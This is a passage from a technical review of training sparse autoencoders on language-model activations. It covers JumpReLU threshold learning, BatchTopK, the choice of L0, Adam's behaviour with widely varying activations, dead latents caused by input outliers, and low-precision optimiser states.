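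Isolated latents with unit decoder norm all have the same best threshold, $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, even if their typical activations differ a hundredfold. (For other decoder norms, the best threshold satisfies $\theta\|\mathbf{d}\|_2 = \sqrt{\lambda}$.) A wide spread of typical activations across latents is therefore not in itself a reason to give them different thresholds.

### Why latents may need different thresholds

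Interference is a better reason. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the gradient for overlapping latents in *Jumping Ahead*. Take the input, subtract the decoder's offset and the contributions of all the other active latents, and let $s_i$ be the dot product of the remainder with $\mathbf{d}_i$. This is the activation that would fit the remainder best. For a decoder vector of length 1, the gradient is

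$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(2\theta_i\,\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid z_i=\theta_i] - \theta_i^2 - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

An isolated latent has $s_i = \theta_i$ at the threshold, which gives the earlier formula. If part of the pre-activation is interference, $s_i$ is smaller than $\theta_i$, and firing adds a vector that is too long.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on a share $h(\theta)$ of the tokens with pre-activation $\theta$, the feature is really present at that strength. On the rest it is absent, and the other latents already explain everything in its direction. Firing then removes $\theta^2$ of error on the first group and adds $\theta^2$ on the second, so the best threshold satisfies

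$$\big(2h(\theta)-1\big)\,\theta^2 = \lambda .$$

The latent should never fire at a level where false alarms outnumber true detections, however small the penalty for firing. The best threshold now depends on the distribution, because $h$ does.

For example, suppose a feature's strengths are log-normal with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.01$. Suppose also that on tokens without the feature, interference makes the pre-activation normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the feature appears on a tenth of tokens, the best threshold is about 0.29, which removes 11% of its true activations. If it appears on one token in 100,000, the best threshold is about 0.52, which removes 26%. With the lower threshold, the rarer feature's latent would have about 200 false firings for every true one.

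A ReLU latent could avoid most of these false firings only by lowering its bias, which would also shrink its true activations.

### Estimating a gradient through the jump

A batch of tokens gives no direct gradient for the threshold $\theta$, because a tiny change in $\theta$ almost certainly crosses no pre-activation and leaves the loss the same. The expected loss does have a gradient, but computing it requires the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated by counting nearby pre-activations.

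They place a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold and use only the tokens whose pre-activations fall inside it. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(I_{it}-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_{it}-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I_{it} = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t).$$

The kernel $K$ is 1 inside the window and 0 outside. For an isolated latent, a token just below the threshold has $I \approx 2\theta^2$, because the reconstruction misses the whole feature. A token just above it has $I = 0$, because the reconstruction is complete. If the two kinds of token are equally common, the average of $I$ is $\theta^2$, as the exact gradient requires.

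In code, the forward pass uses the true JumpReLU and the true count of active latents. The backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces their derivatives with respect to $\theta$, otherwise zero, with $-\theta/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the window. Automatic differentiation then produces the formula above. The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train purely for reconstruction.

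Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with smoother kernels, but the kernel's width needs tuning. A narrow window contains few tokens, so the estimate is noisy. Widening it brings in tokens far from the threshold, which biases the estimate. With inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1, they found that a width of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models and layers. *SynthSAEBench* uses the same method on its artificial data but sets both $\varepsilon$ and the initial threshold to 1, which is 1,000 times their original values. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still lists the width as an extra setting that JumpReLU requires.

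If activations span several powers of ten, no single width suits every threshold. The table shows a width of 0.1 applied to log-normal activations with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$.

| Threshold | Window | Width ÷ threshold | Share of activations in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.95 to 10.05 | 1% | 0.1% |

In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a feature that appears on 1% of tokens has about 41 activations. At a threshold of 0.1, about four of them fall in the window. At a threshold of 10, the window contains one activation every 24 batches on average, and the gradient is zero in the other batches.

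A wider window provides more data for estimating the gradient at large thresholds but biases the estimate at small ones. With the same distribution, $\lambda = 0.01$, and a width of 2, the window around a small threshold includes about half the activations. The estimated gradient reaches zero at a threshold of about 0.18, although the best threshold is 0.1.

### Learning the logarithm of the threshold

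Suppose that training adjusts $t = \ln\theta$ in place of $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for an isolated latent becomes

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \theta\,\frac{dL}{d\theta} = (\theta^2-\lambda)\,\theta\,p(\theta) = (\theta^2-\lambda)\,g(t),$$

where $g$ is the density of the pre-activation on a log scale. If activations are log-normal, $g$ is a bell curve. In the example with $\sigma = 2$, the ordinary density is 100 times as high at 0.1 as at 10, but the log-scale density is 0.10 at both.

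Changing the parameter from $\theta$ to $t=\log\theta$ doesn't remove every effect of scale, because $\theta^2-\lambda$ is still in the units of the squared error. Near the optimum, the gradient is about $2\lambda\,g(t)$ times the remaining distance in $t$, so plain gradient descent would be slowest for the smallest thresholds. The Adam optimiser largely corrects for this by rescaling gradients. A step of a given size in $t$ changes every threshold by the same percentage, whereas a step of 0.0001 in $\theta$ would change a threshold of 0.001 by 10% and a threshold of 1 by 0.01%.

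The logarithm also leaves the window's width fixed in ordinary units, so the estimate of $g$ still has the same bias at small thresholds and the same shortage of data at large ones. One could make the width proportional to the threshold, for example with $\varepsilon = 0.5\,\theta$. The window would then contain about 5% of the log-normal activations at thresholds of both 0.1 and 10. However, its width would approach zero as the threshold did, so it would need a minimum.

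*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a similar relative scale for a different purpose, initialising a new autoencoder from a trained one. It measures each pre-activation's distance from its threshold as a fraction of the threshold. Dead latents with thresholds near zero would make the encoder's scale explode, so the method treats any threshold below a tenth of the median as equal to a tenth of the median.

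### DeepMind's recipe and Anthropic's

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the logarithm of each threshold, mainly to keep thresholds positive. Anthropic kept the logarithm in its January 2025 recipe but changed most of the other design choices.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned parameter | $\ln\theta$ | $\ln\theta$ |
| Input scale | mean squared length 1 | mean length $\sqrt{n}$ |
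| Window width $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | 2 |
| Width relative to vector length, $n = 2{,}304$ | 0.1% | about 4% |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | 1.105 or 0.1 (see below) |
| Sparsity penalty | L0 | tanh |
| What the sparsity penalty trains | thresholds | all parameters |
| Penalty on inactive latents | none | small |
| Sparsity penalty reaches full strength | after 10,000 steps | at the end of training |

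The two widths differ by a factor of 2,000, mostly because the inputs are scaled differently. Relative to the activation vectors in a model with 2,304 dimensions, Anthropic's window is about 40 times as wide. This wider window collects far more data per batch but introduces more bias for small thresholds.

Anthropic's initial threshold is ambiguous. The recipe defines $t$ as the log threshold and initializes it to 0.1, which taken literally means the threshold starts at $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. The window supports this reading, since it would then run from 0.105 to 2.105 and stay just above zero. A threshold of 0.1 would instead give a window from −0.9 to 1.1, which would include many negative pre-activations.

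But the recipe's notation isn't consistent. The derivative of JumpReLU with respect to $t$ inside the window should be $-\theta^2/\varepsilon$, but the published formula gives $-\theta/\varepsilon$, which is the derivative with respect to $\theta$. The missing factor of $\theta$ is positive, so it doesn't affect where the reconstruction error and the tanh penalty balance. The inconsistency does make it more plausible that 0.1 was meant as the threshold itself. The literal reading still seems more likely, but someone reproducing the recipe should try both.

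The tanh penalty also changes what the window estimates. Automatic differentiation approximates how much the loss changes when an activation jumps from 0 to $\theta$ by multiplying the size of the jump by the slope of the loss, averaged over tokens on either side of the threshold. The result is exact for the squared error, whose slope is linear, but not for the tanh penalty. At a threshold of 1.105, the penalty changes by about $\lambda_S$, but the estimate is about $2.2\,\lambda_S$ (taking the slope at zero from the positive side). The formula $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$ is therefore a poor guide to thresholds in Anthropic's recipe.

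The tanh penalty depends on the activation's size, so it also gives the encoder and decoder a gradient. The encoder can respond by lowering weak pre-activations, so sparsity doesn't depend on the threshold alone.

For latents that don't fire, Anthropic adds

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}.$$

In the formula as written, an inactive latent has $f_i = 0$, so the penalty equals the latent's threshold times its decoder norm and mainly pushes the threshold down. Anthropic calls this term the "pre-act loss", which suggests that $f_i$ might stand for the pre-activation. In that case the penalty would also push the encoder towards making the latent fire.

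Either way, the term is tiny for latents that fire regularly. With a threshold of 1.105 and a decoder norm of 1, it adds about $3.3\times10^{-6}$ per token. At $\lambda_S = 20$, the sparsity penalty adds the same amount per token on average for a strongly activating latent that fires on one token in six million. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful against dead latents, but said it hadn't tested all of the recipe's choices separately.

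Practitioners have found the original method slow. In one informal account, L0 hardly fell during the first billion tokens or so, and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect. The low initial threshold may be part of the reason. With the original learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and steady gradients, Adam needs about 66,000 steps to raise a threshold from 0.001 to 0.1, or about 270 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. Noisy gradients would make it slower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, which gave the thresholds ample time to rise.

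*Sparse but Wrong* independently tests Anthropic's recipe. It uses the same width, tanh coefficient and penalty on inactive latents, but when training on language models it increases the sparsity penalty over only the first 100 million tokens. The recipe also worked on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. This supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show which of Anthropic's changes helped.

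### One threshold for all latents

TopK and BatchTopK need no density estimate because they select activations by rank. Taking the logarithm of every positive pre-activation would leave the selection unchanged, so both methods select in the same way whether the values span one order of magnitude or five.

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to using a separate sparsity penalty coefficient for each token, while BatchTopK uses one for the whole batch. For isolated latents, a BatchTopK cut-off of $c$ corresponds to an L0 penalty coefficient of $c^2$. Since all isolated latents should have the same threshold, BatchTopK is close to ideal for them. TopK's coefficient is high on tokens with many strong features and low on tokens with few, where it may keep interference to reach $k$.

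In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B with TopK. They multiplied each activation by its decoder norm before ranking, so that latents were ranked by the length of their contributions to the reconstruction. After training, they replaced the ranking with a single threshold, chosen so that $K$ latents fire on average. This let them set L0 in advance, and the finished autoencoders never silence a latent merely because others are stronger.

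*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that converting a TopK autoencoder to a fixed threshold preserves the average L0 but not which features are selected on each token. L0 can also drift on new data. He and colleagues trained with $K = 50$ on texts of 1,024 tokens. By the end of texts of 8,192 tokens, L0 had risen to 55 and the squared error had increased by 12%.

Vector length is one likely cause of variation in L0 between tokens, and its effect depends on the log-spread $\sigma$. Suppose 1,000 latents have log-normal positive pre-activations on a token, with no biases, and a fixed threshold passes the largest 50. Doubling the vector's length raises the number that pass to about 170 if $\sigma = 1$, but only to about 97 if $\sigma = 2$. TopK would keep 50 in both cases. A wide distribution makes L0 less sensitive to vector length because fewer activations lie just below the threshold.

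Long vectors don't always activate many latents. In the BatchTopK autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues examined, start-of-text markers had the fewest active latents of any tokens. A marker's vector is long but nearly the same every time, so a single dedicated latent may reproduce most of it.

Direct comparisons between BatchTopK and JumpReLU give mixed results. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better at every sparsity level they tested, in squared error and in how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error throughout, but gave better text prediction only at $k = 16$, not at 32 or 64. They trained on a billion tokens, set the JumpReLU width to 0.001 for both models, and did not mention scaling the inputs. Their results may therefore understate what a well-tuned JumpReLU autoencoder can do.

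*Sparse but Wrong* compares BatchTopK with Anthropic's version of JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2b using sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can predict labels for a text from only a few latents. The two methods performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at high L0. JumpReLU's thresholds were on average far lower than BatchTopK's global threshold, and they increased and varied more between latents as L0 rose. This fits the idea that some latents need higher thresholds than others, though the two methods also have different training losses.

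Encoder biases can partly substitute for separate thresholds in a BatchTopK autoencoder, where they varied more between latents than in JumpReLU. If the shared threshold is 3, a latent with a bias of −2 fires only when its dot product with the input exceeds 5. But a dot product of 5.1 then gives an activation of 3.1. Because the bias changes the activation's size as well as whether the latent fires, it can also distort a histogram of log activations.

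L0 is hard to control when the threshold is learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}}-1)^2$ and came close to their targets on Gemma 2 9B. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty but adds random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold. With a target of 256, L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and at another level it exceeded the target by 30%. The paper attributes this to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than training could lower it. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 fixed throughout.

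### When L0 is too low or too high

Setting L0 helps only if one knows what it should be. Researchers usually treat it as a free choice that trades off fewer active latents against lower reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that some values are wrong because they make latents mix features.

The clearest experiment used five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. Another, with L0 set to 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

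A short calculation shows why training rewards this. Suppose feature A is active at strength 1, feature B is also present with probability $q$ at strength $m$, and the L0 limit leaves no room for B's latent. If A's decoder vector contains an amount $\alpha$ of B's direction, the expected error in that direction is

$$q(m-\alpha)^2 + (1-q)\,\alpha^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = qm$. Mixing in that amount reduces the error from $qm^2$ to $q(1-q)m^2$. With $q = 0.6$ and $m = 1$, it falls from 0.60 to 0.24.

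On the larger artificial dataset, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with L0 set to 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the correct features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Judging autoencoders by their error at a given L0 would therefore favour the trained autoencoder over the one with the correct features.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but less thoroughly. An L0 of 18 left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. The starting value also mattered. An autoencoder whose L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 moved from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

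Two of the recipes above happen to start on the safer side. Anthropic sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, and He and colleagues gradually lower the number of active latents to $K$ over the first tenth of training.

The true L0 of a real language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes detecting mixing indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder vectors should be more alike. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, the L0 at which sparse probing also worked best. Many public autoencoders, including those of He and colleagues, have an L0 below 100.

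The figure of 200 is approximate. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, and it predicted probing performance less well at high L0. The measure is better at ruling out values much too low than at identifying the best one. The experiments cover only a few layers of two small models.

A single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others. On Gemma-2-2b, most projections of the inputs onto the BatchTopK decoder vectors were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of large projections appeared at 750, suggesting that some latents had become worse. Different thresholds for different latents could reduce this problem, and may explain JumpReLU's advantage at high L0.

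If feature strengths are log-normal with a large $\sigma$, the true L0 becomes a less useful target because it counts every feature that is present, however weak. In the calculation above, the gain from mixing features is $q^2m^2$, so leaving out a feature a hundredth as strong creates only a ten-thousandth of the incentive to mix. At $\sigma = 2$, an autoencoder could set the weakest half of all activations to zero with almost no increase in squared error. Its L0 would be half the true value, but mixing features would bring little gain. The artificial features in *Sparse but Wrong* had normally distributed strengths with negative values set to zero, so its experiments don't test this case.

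## How do very large and very small activations affect the optimiser?

After each batch of tokens, the optimiser changes every weight by an amount that depends on the gradient of the loss. For the squared error, one token contributes

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{d}_i} = -2 f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

to the gradient of latent $i$'s decoder vector. If two tokens have equally long reconstruction errors, an activation of 10 contributes 100 times as much as an activation of 0.1. Tokens on which the latent is silent contribute nothing.

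The difference is often larger, because a strong feature also leaves a large error when the autoencoder misses it. Early in training, when a latent reproduces only a small part of its feature, the contribution grows with the square of the activation. Later, most of the error comes from other features, so the contribution grows only in proportion to the activation.

A few large activations also make the gradient noisy. If most of each error is noise unrelated to the activation, a gradient averaged over $N$ log-normal activations is as noisy, relative to its size, as one averaged over $N e^{-\sigma^2}$ equal activations. This effective sample size is 37% of $N$ at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.8% at $\sigma = 2$. If each contribution to the gradient grows with the square of the activation, the effective sample size is 1.8% of $N$ at $\sigma = 1$.

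### What Adam corrects

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square. Leaving out a correction that matters only at the start of training, the equations that *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out are

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

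The learning rate is $\eta$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 100, so the step stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

A difference in typical strength between latents has little effect on how fast Adam trains their decoder vectors. Suppose two isolated latents fire equally often, A always at strength 10 and B always at 0.1. Early in training, A's decoder gradient is 10,000 times as large as B's. Plain gradient descent would move A's decoder vector 10,000 times as far as B's, but Adam moves both equally far.

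Now suppose B fires at 10 on 1% of its tokens and at 0.1 on the rest. The 1% of tokens with strong activations supply 99% of B's gradient. Adam divides the whole gradient by one number per parameter, so these tokens keep their 99% share. Adam can therefore correct for differences between latents but not between tokens of the same latent.

Equal steps also suit some parameters better than others. The encoder multiplies its rows by the input, so the same change to both rows raises A's activation 100 times as much as B's, which is what A needs. Biases have the same units as activations. If each latent needs a bias equal to a tenth of its usual strength, A's bias must reach 1 and B's only 0.01. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and a steady gradient, that takes about 3,300 steps for A and 33 for B. (A threshold has the same problem unless training adjusts its logarithm.)

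Rare large activations can also disturb a latent's later steps. Suppose a latent fires in every batch, and one activation is ten times as large as usual, with an error ten times as long. The gradient is then 100 times its usual size. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this one batch moves a parameter by about $30\eta$ over the next few dozen steps. It also raises $\sqrt{v}$ to 3.3 times its usual value, so ordinary gradients produce steps 30% as large as before. Steps take about 1,200 batches to return to half their usual size.

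All these effects follow from Adam's equations when activations span a wide range, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much they matter in a real SAE. Such an experiment would have to vary only the log-spread. The studies below vary other things, such as vector length, the average input or numerical precision.

### Epsilon and gradient clipping

Adam's updates are independent of gradient scale only while $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$. Gao and colleagues found that averaging over a batch can make gradients too small for this condition to hold. They used $\varepsilon = 6.25\times10^{-10}$ in many experiments and an even smaller value in some of their largest runs. Once $\varepsilon$ was small enough, they saw little benefit from tuning it further.

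Most of their batches had 131,072 tokens. Suppose a latent fires once in every batch, with a reconstruction error of 0.01 in one coordinate each time. The table shows the gradient for the matching entry of the decoder vector and Adam's step as a fraction of $\eta$.

| | Activation 0.1 | Activation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $1.5\times10^{-9}$ |
| Step with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 60% | 13% |
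| Step with $\varepsilon = 6.25\times10^{-10}$ | 96% | 71% |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, the weaker latent moves less than a quarter as far as the stronger one, so part of the imbalance that Adam should remove remains. A wide range of activations makes this worse, because a single $\varepsilon$ has to work for the weakest latents too. But Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to batch averaging and don't mention the range of activations.

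*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, used $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ with batches of 4,096 tokens. At that batch size, a single activation produces a gradient 32 times as large as in the table, and the two steps become 98% and 83% of $\eta$. The two values of $\varepsilon$ may therefore differ mainly because of batch size.

Gradient clipping addresses the opposite problem by shortening any gradient longer than a set limit. Gao and colleagues needed it for their GPT-4 autoencoders, which otherwise became unstable or diverged at higher learning rates. It substantially changed the loss they could reach with a given amount of computation, but not the loss after training to convergence. They didn't use it for GPT-2 small.

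Adam already corrects for gradients that are always large, so a need for clipping suggests that some batches had much larger gradients than others. Rare large activations could cause this, but Gao and colleagues don't identify the cause. Unusually long inputs can't be the cause, because they scaled every input to length 1. Their auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reproduce the remaining error, could also be responsible, since it occasionally gave invalid values at large scale.

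### Latents that rarely fire

Adam corrects only partly for differences in firing frequency. If a latent receives the same gradient in one batch out of every $T$ and none in the others, each firing moves a parameter by about $\sqrt{T}\,\eta$ in total, provided $T$ is well below 1,000. A latent that fires in one batch out of 100 therefore learns a tenth as fast as one that fires in every batch, whereas under plain gradient descent it would learn a hundredth as fast. For much rarer latents, the movement per firing levels off at about $32\eta$.

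A sudden movement of $32\eta$ can do damage. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes a related effect called stale momentum, found while training networks on small images. Under Adam, some neurons stopped responding to any image in the training or validation data, yet the optimiser kept changing their weights. In a toy test with a single weight and occasional gradients, Adam made unusually large updates when the gradient returned. Plain gradient descent without momentum worked better than Adam on the images.

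*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes dead latents in SAEs to the same effect, but describes momentum as building up while a latent is silent. In the equations above, $m$ and $v$ both shrink when the gradient is zero. Momentum $m$ decays to almost zero within 100 silent steps, while $v$ takes thousands. The update when the latent next fires is large because $\sqrt{v}$ has become small.

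The paper's remedy is SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and running averages only when the latent is active. Each firing then moves a parameter by about $\eta$, however long the latent was inactive, so latents that rarely fire should be less likely to die but should also learn more slowly. The paper reports that latents died at a substantially lower rate in large-scale training with SparseAdam.

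*Gemma Scope* set $\beta_1 = 0$, so a latent's weights stop moving as soon as the latent stops firing. But when a latent fires after thousands of batches without firing, its weights still move by the full $32\eta$, all in one step.

When a latent fires after a long inactive period, Adam takes a step of the same size for an activation of 0.1 as for one of 10, unless $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter. Stale momentum therefore results from the wide range of firing frequencies, and it would occur even if all latents fired at the same strength.

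### Does equalising the gradients help?

For an active latent, the gradient of the encoder row is the input vector multiplied by a number that depends on the error, so longer inputs produce larger encoder gradients. Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested whether this harms training in *Size Doesn't Matter*. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, using an encoder that multiplies the cosine between the encoder row and the input by a learned power of the input's length. An ordinary encoder corresponds to a power of 1, and the learned power settled at about 0.26.

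In sparse probing with a single latent, the ordinary autoencoder had an average accuracy of 0.667 and the modified one 0.808. Naihin and Stambler tested whether unequal gradients explained the gap. In the ordinary autoencoder, the median gradient was 1.6 to 2.0 times as large for the quarter of inputs with the largest norms as for the quarter with the smallest. Reweighting the loss to equalise the gradients closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the gap. They attribute most of the rest to how latents are selected, because an input with a large norm has higher pre-activations across the board and so takes up more of the batch's limited number of active latents.

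This is the most direct evidence against the idea that large gradients from a few tokens cause most of the harm. But the imbalance it removed was in the length of inputs, and was at most about twofold. A latent's activations would vary far more than that if they were log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, and reweighting whole tokens wouldn't equalise them.

Activations that start too large can do more damage than ones that start too small, as two of Naihin and Stambler's failed designs show. On one layer of Mistral-7B, the input vectors had a length of about 6.3, but the encoder's initial scale was 64, so activations started about ten times too large and every latent died. On a layer of Qwen3-8B where the inputs were about 407 long, the same initial scale made activations too small, but training recovered because latents with weak activations still receive gradients, unlike dead ones.

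In another design, each latent learned its own power of the input length, starting from 0. Latents that happened to fire more often early in training raised their powers and produced larger activations on long inputs. These activations took more of the places available under BatchTopK, which raised the shared cut-off and silenced other latents. About 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within 500 steps. Making the latents share a base value and learn only their differences from it reduced the proportion dead at the end from 83.4% to 0.4%.

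Delisle and Tan removed a source of very large values from the input by subtracting the dominant direction that massive activations create. They trained the autoencoder on the remainder and added the direction back afterwards. This reduced the squared error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The improvement could come from better-balanced gradients, or from freeing latents that had been used to reproduce the dominant direction.

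*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a correlation that also fits the idea that strong features are easier to learn. Latents that reappeared when the autoencoder started from different random weights were more likely than the others to have very high average magnitudes. They also fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18%. This could also explain why they reappeared, so the correlation doesn't show that strength made them reproducible.

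### Dead latents and outliers in the input

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the same TopK settings left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Outlier dimensions explain the difference. These are entries of the activity vector that are large and nearly constant on every token.

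At the start of training, the biases are zero, and a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{fixed shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})}_{\text{varying signal}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activity vector. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose weight on that entry is 0.01 gets a shift of +10 and fires on every token. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires.

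The paper's measure of outlier severity is the ratio mentioned earlier, $\gamma = \|\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|/\|\mathbf{s}\|$, where $\mathbf{s}$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the shrinkage ratio.) For random encoder rows and a normally distributed signal, the share of latents that never exceed zero on 100,000 tokens is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$. This is 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. The share is larger with TopK, where a latent must be among the $k$ largest to activate. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, about 94% never reach the top 64 at $\gamma = 5$, and about 98% never do at $\gamma = 15$.

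Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that never got above zero, and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top $k$. Raising $\gamma$ directly in artificial data increased the number of dead latents, so the relationship is causal there.

Many latents that are dead only because TopK selects others over them revive during training, as the activations of the selected latents shrink. Latents whose pre-activations are always negative can't revive until the bias learns to subtract the average vector. In artificial data, the bias had learned about 99% of the average within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less, but only 50% to 70% after two million steps when $\gamma$ was 30 or more.

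The reason is similar to why latent A's bias is slow in the earlier example. A small change in an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is large, but a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input. In the paper's test of this, the optimiser moved every parameter by the same amount at each step. Latents learned to reproduce the average within a few thousand steps. After a million steps, the bias had learned about 60% of an average of length 10 and almost none of an average of length 200. Once latents reproduce the average, little error is left to train the bias, which slows it further.

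Gao and colleagues found that the learning rate of this bias hardly mattered. But they initialised the bias near the centre of the data, so it didn't have far to move.

The paper's remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activity vectors, which removes the shift before training begins. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 83% to near zero in the protein model ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. On one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, and almost none with the centred bias. The number of known biological concepts captured by at least one latent rose from 73 to 127.

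The remedy failed on Evo1, a genomic model, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions enter the top $k$. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction fixed this.

The choice of centre can matter too. In four of 19 models, a few extremely long vectors pulled the mean away from the typical token. On one layer of ModernBERT, starting the bias at the mean raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Starting it at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced the share to zero.

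These results concern outliers in the SAE's input and don't show whether latents have log-normal activations. An outlier dimension kills latents because it barely varies. If an activity vector were a sum of many independent, orthogonal log-normal features, each active on a small share $p$ of tokens, $\gamma$ would be about $\sqrt{p}\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}$. With $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.06, which is far too low to kill latents in this way, and a larger log-spread $\sigma$ would lower it further.

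Heavy tails can even keep latents alive. On one layer of ESM3, the largest signal a random latent received was typically 8.0 standard deviations above its average, compared with 4.3 for normally distributed data. A few extreme tokens could therefore activate latents that the formula counted as dead. Outliers were also generally less of a problem in language models, and autoencoders could be trained without dead latents on every language model tested.

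### Training with low-precision numbers

Adam's two running averages together use twice as much memory as the weights at the same precision. In a post online by August 2026, chanind-goodfire of the interpretability company Goodfire tested how low that precision can go. Training with 262,144 latents needed 49.57 GiB of memory at full 32-bit precision, but 22.46 GiB with 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages.

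The main experiment compared eleven combinations of precision settings on BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. Training left out the first token of every sequence, where vectors are unusually long. The table shows the reconstruction error on these first tokens in Gemma, relative to full precision. All rows except the first use 16-bit weights.

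| Precision of Adam's averages | Relative error | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (full precision) | 1.000 | 3 |
| 16-bit | 1.220 | 1 |
| 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.104 | 3 |
| 8-bit integers | 23.46 | 3 |
| 4-bit integers | 24.41 | 3 |
| 8-bit floating point | 65.68 | 3 |

Lowering the precision of the weights or the matrix multiplications alone made almost no difference, though those results each come from one seed.

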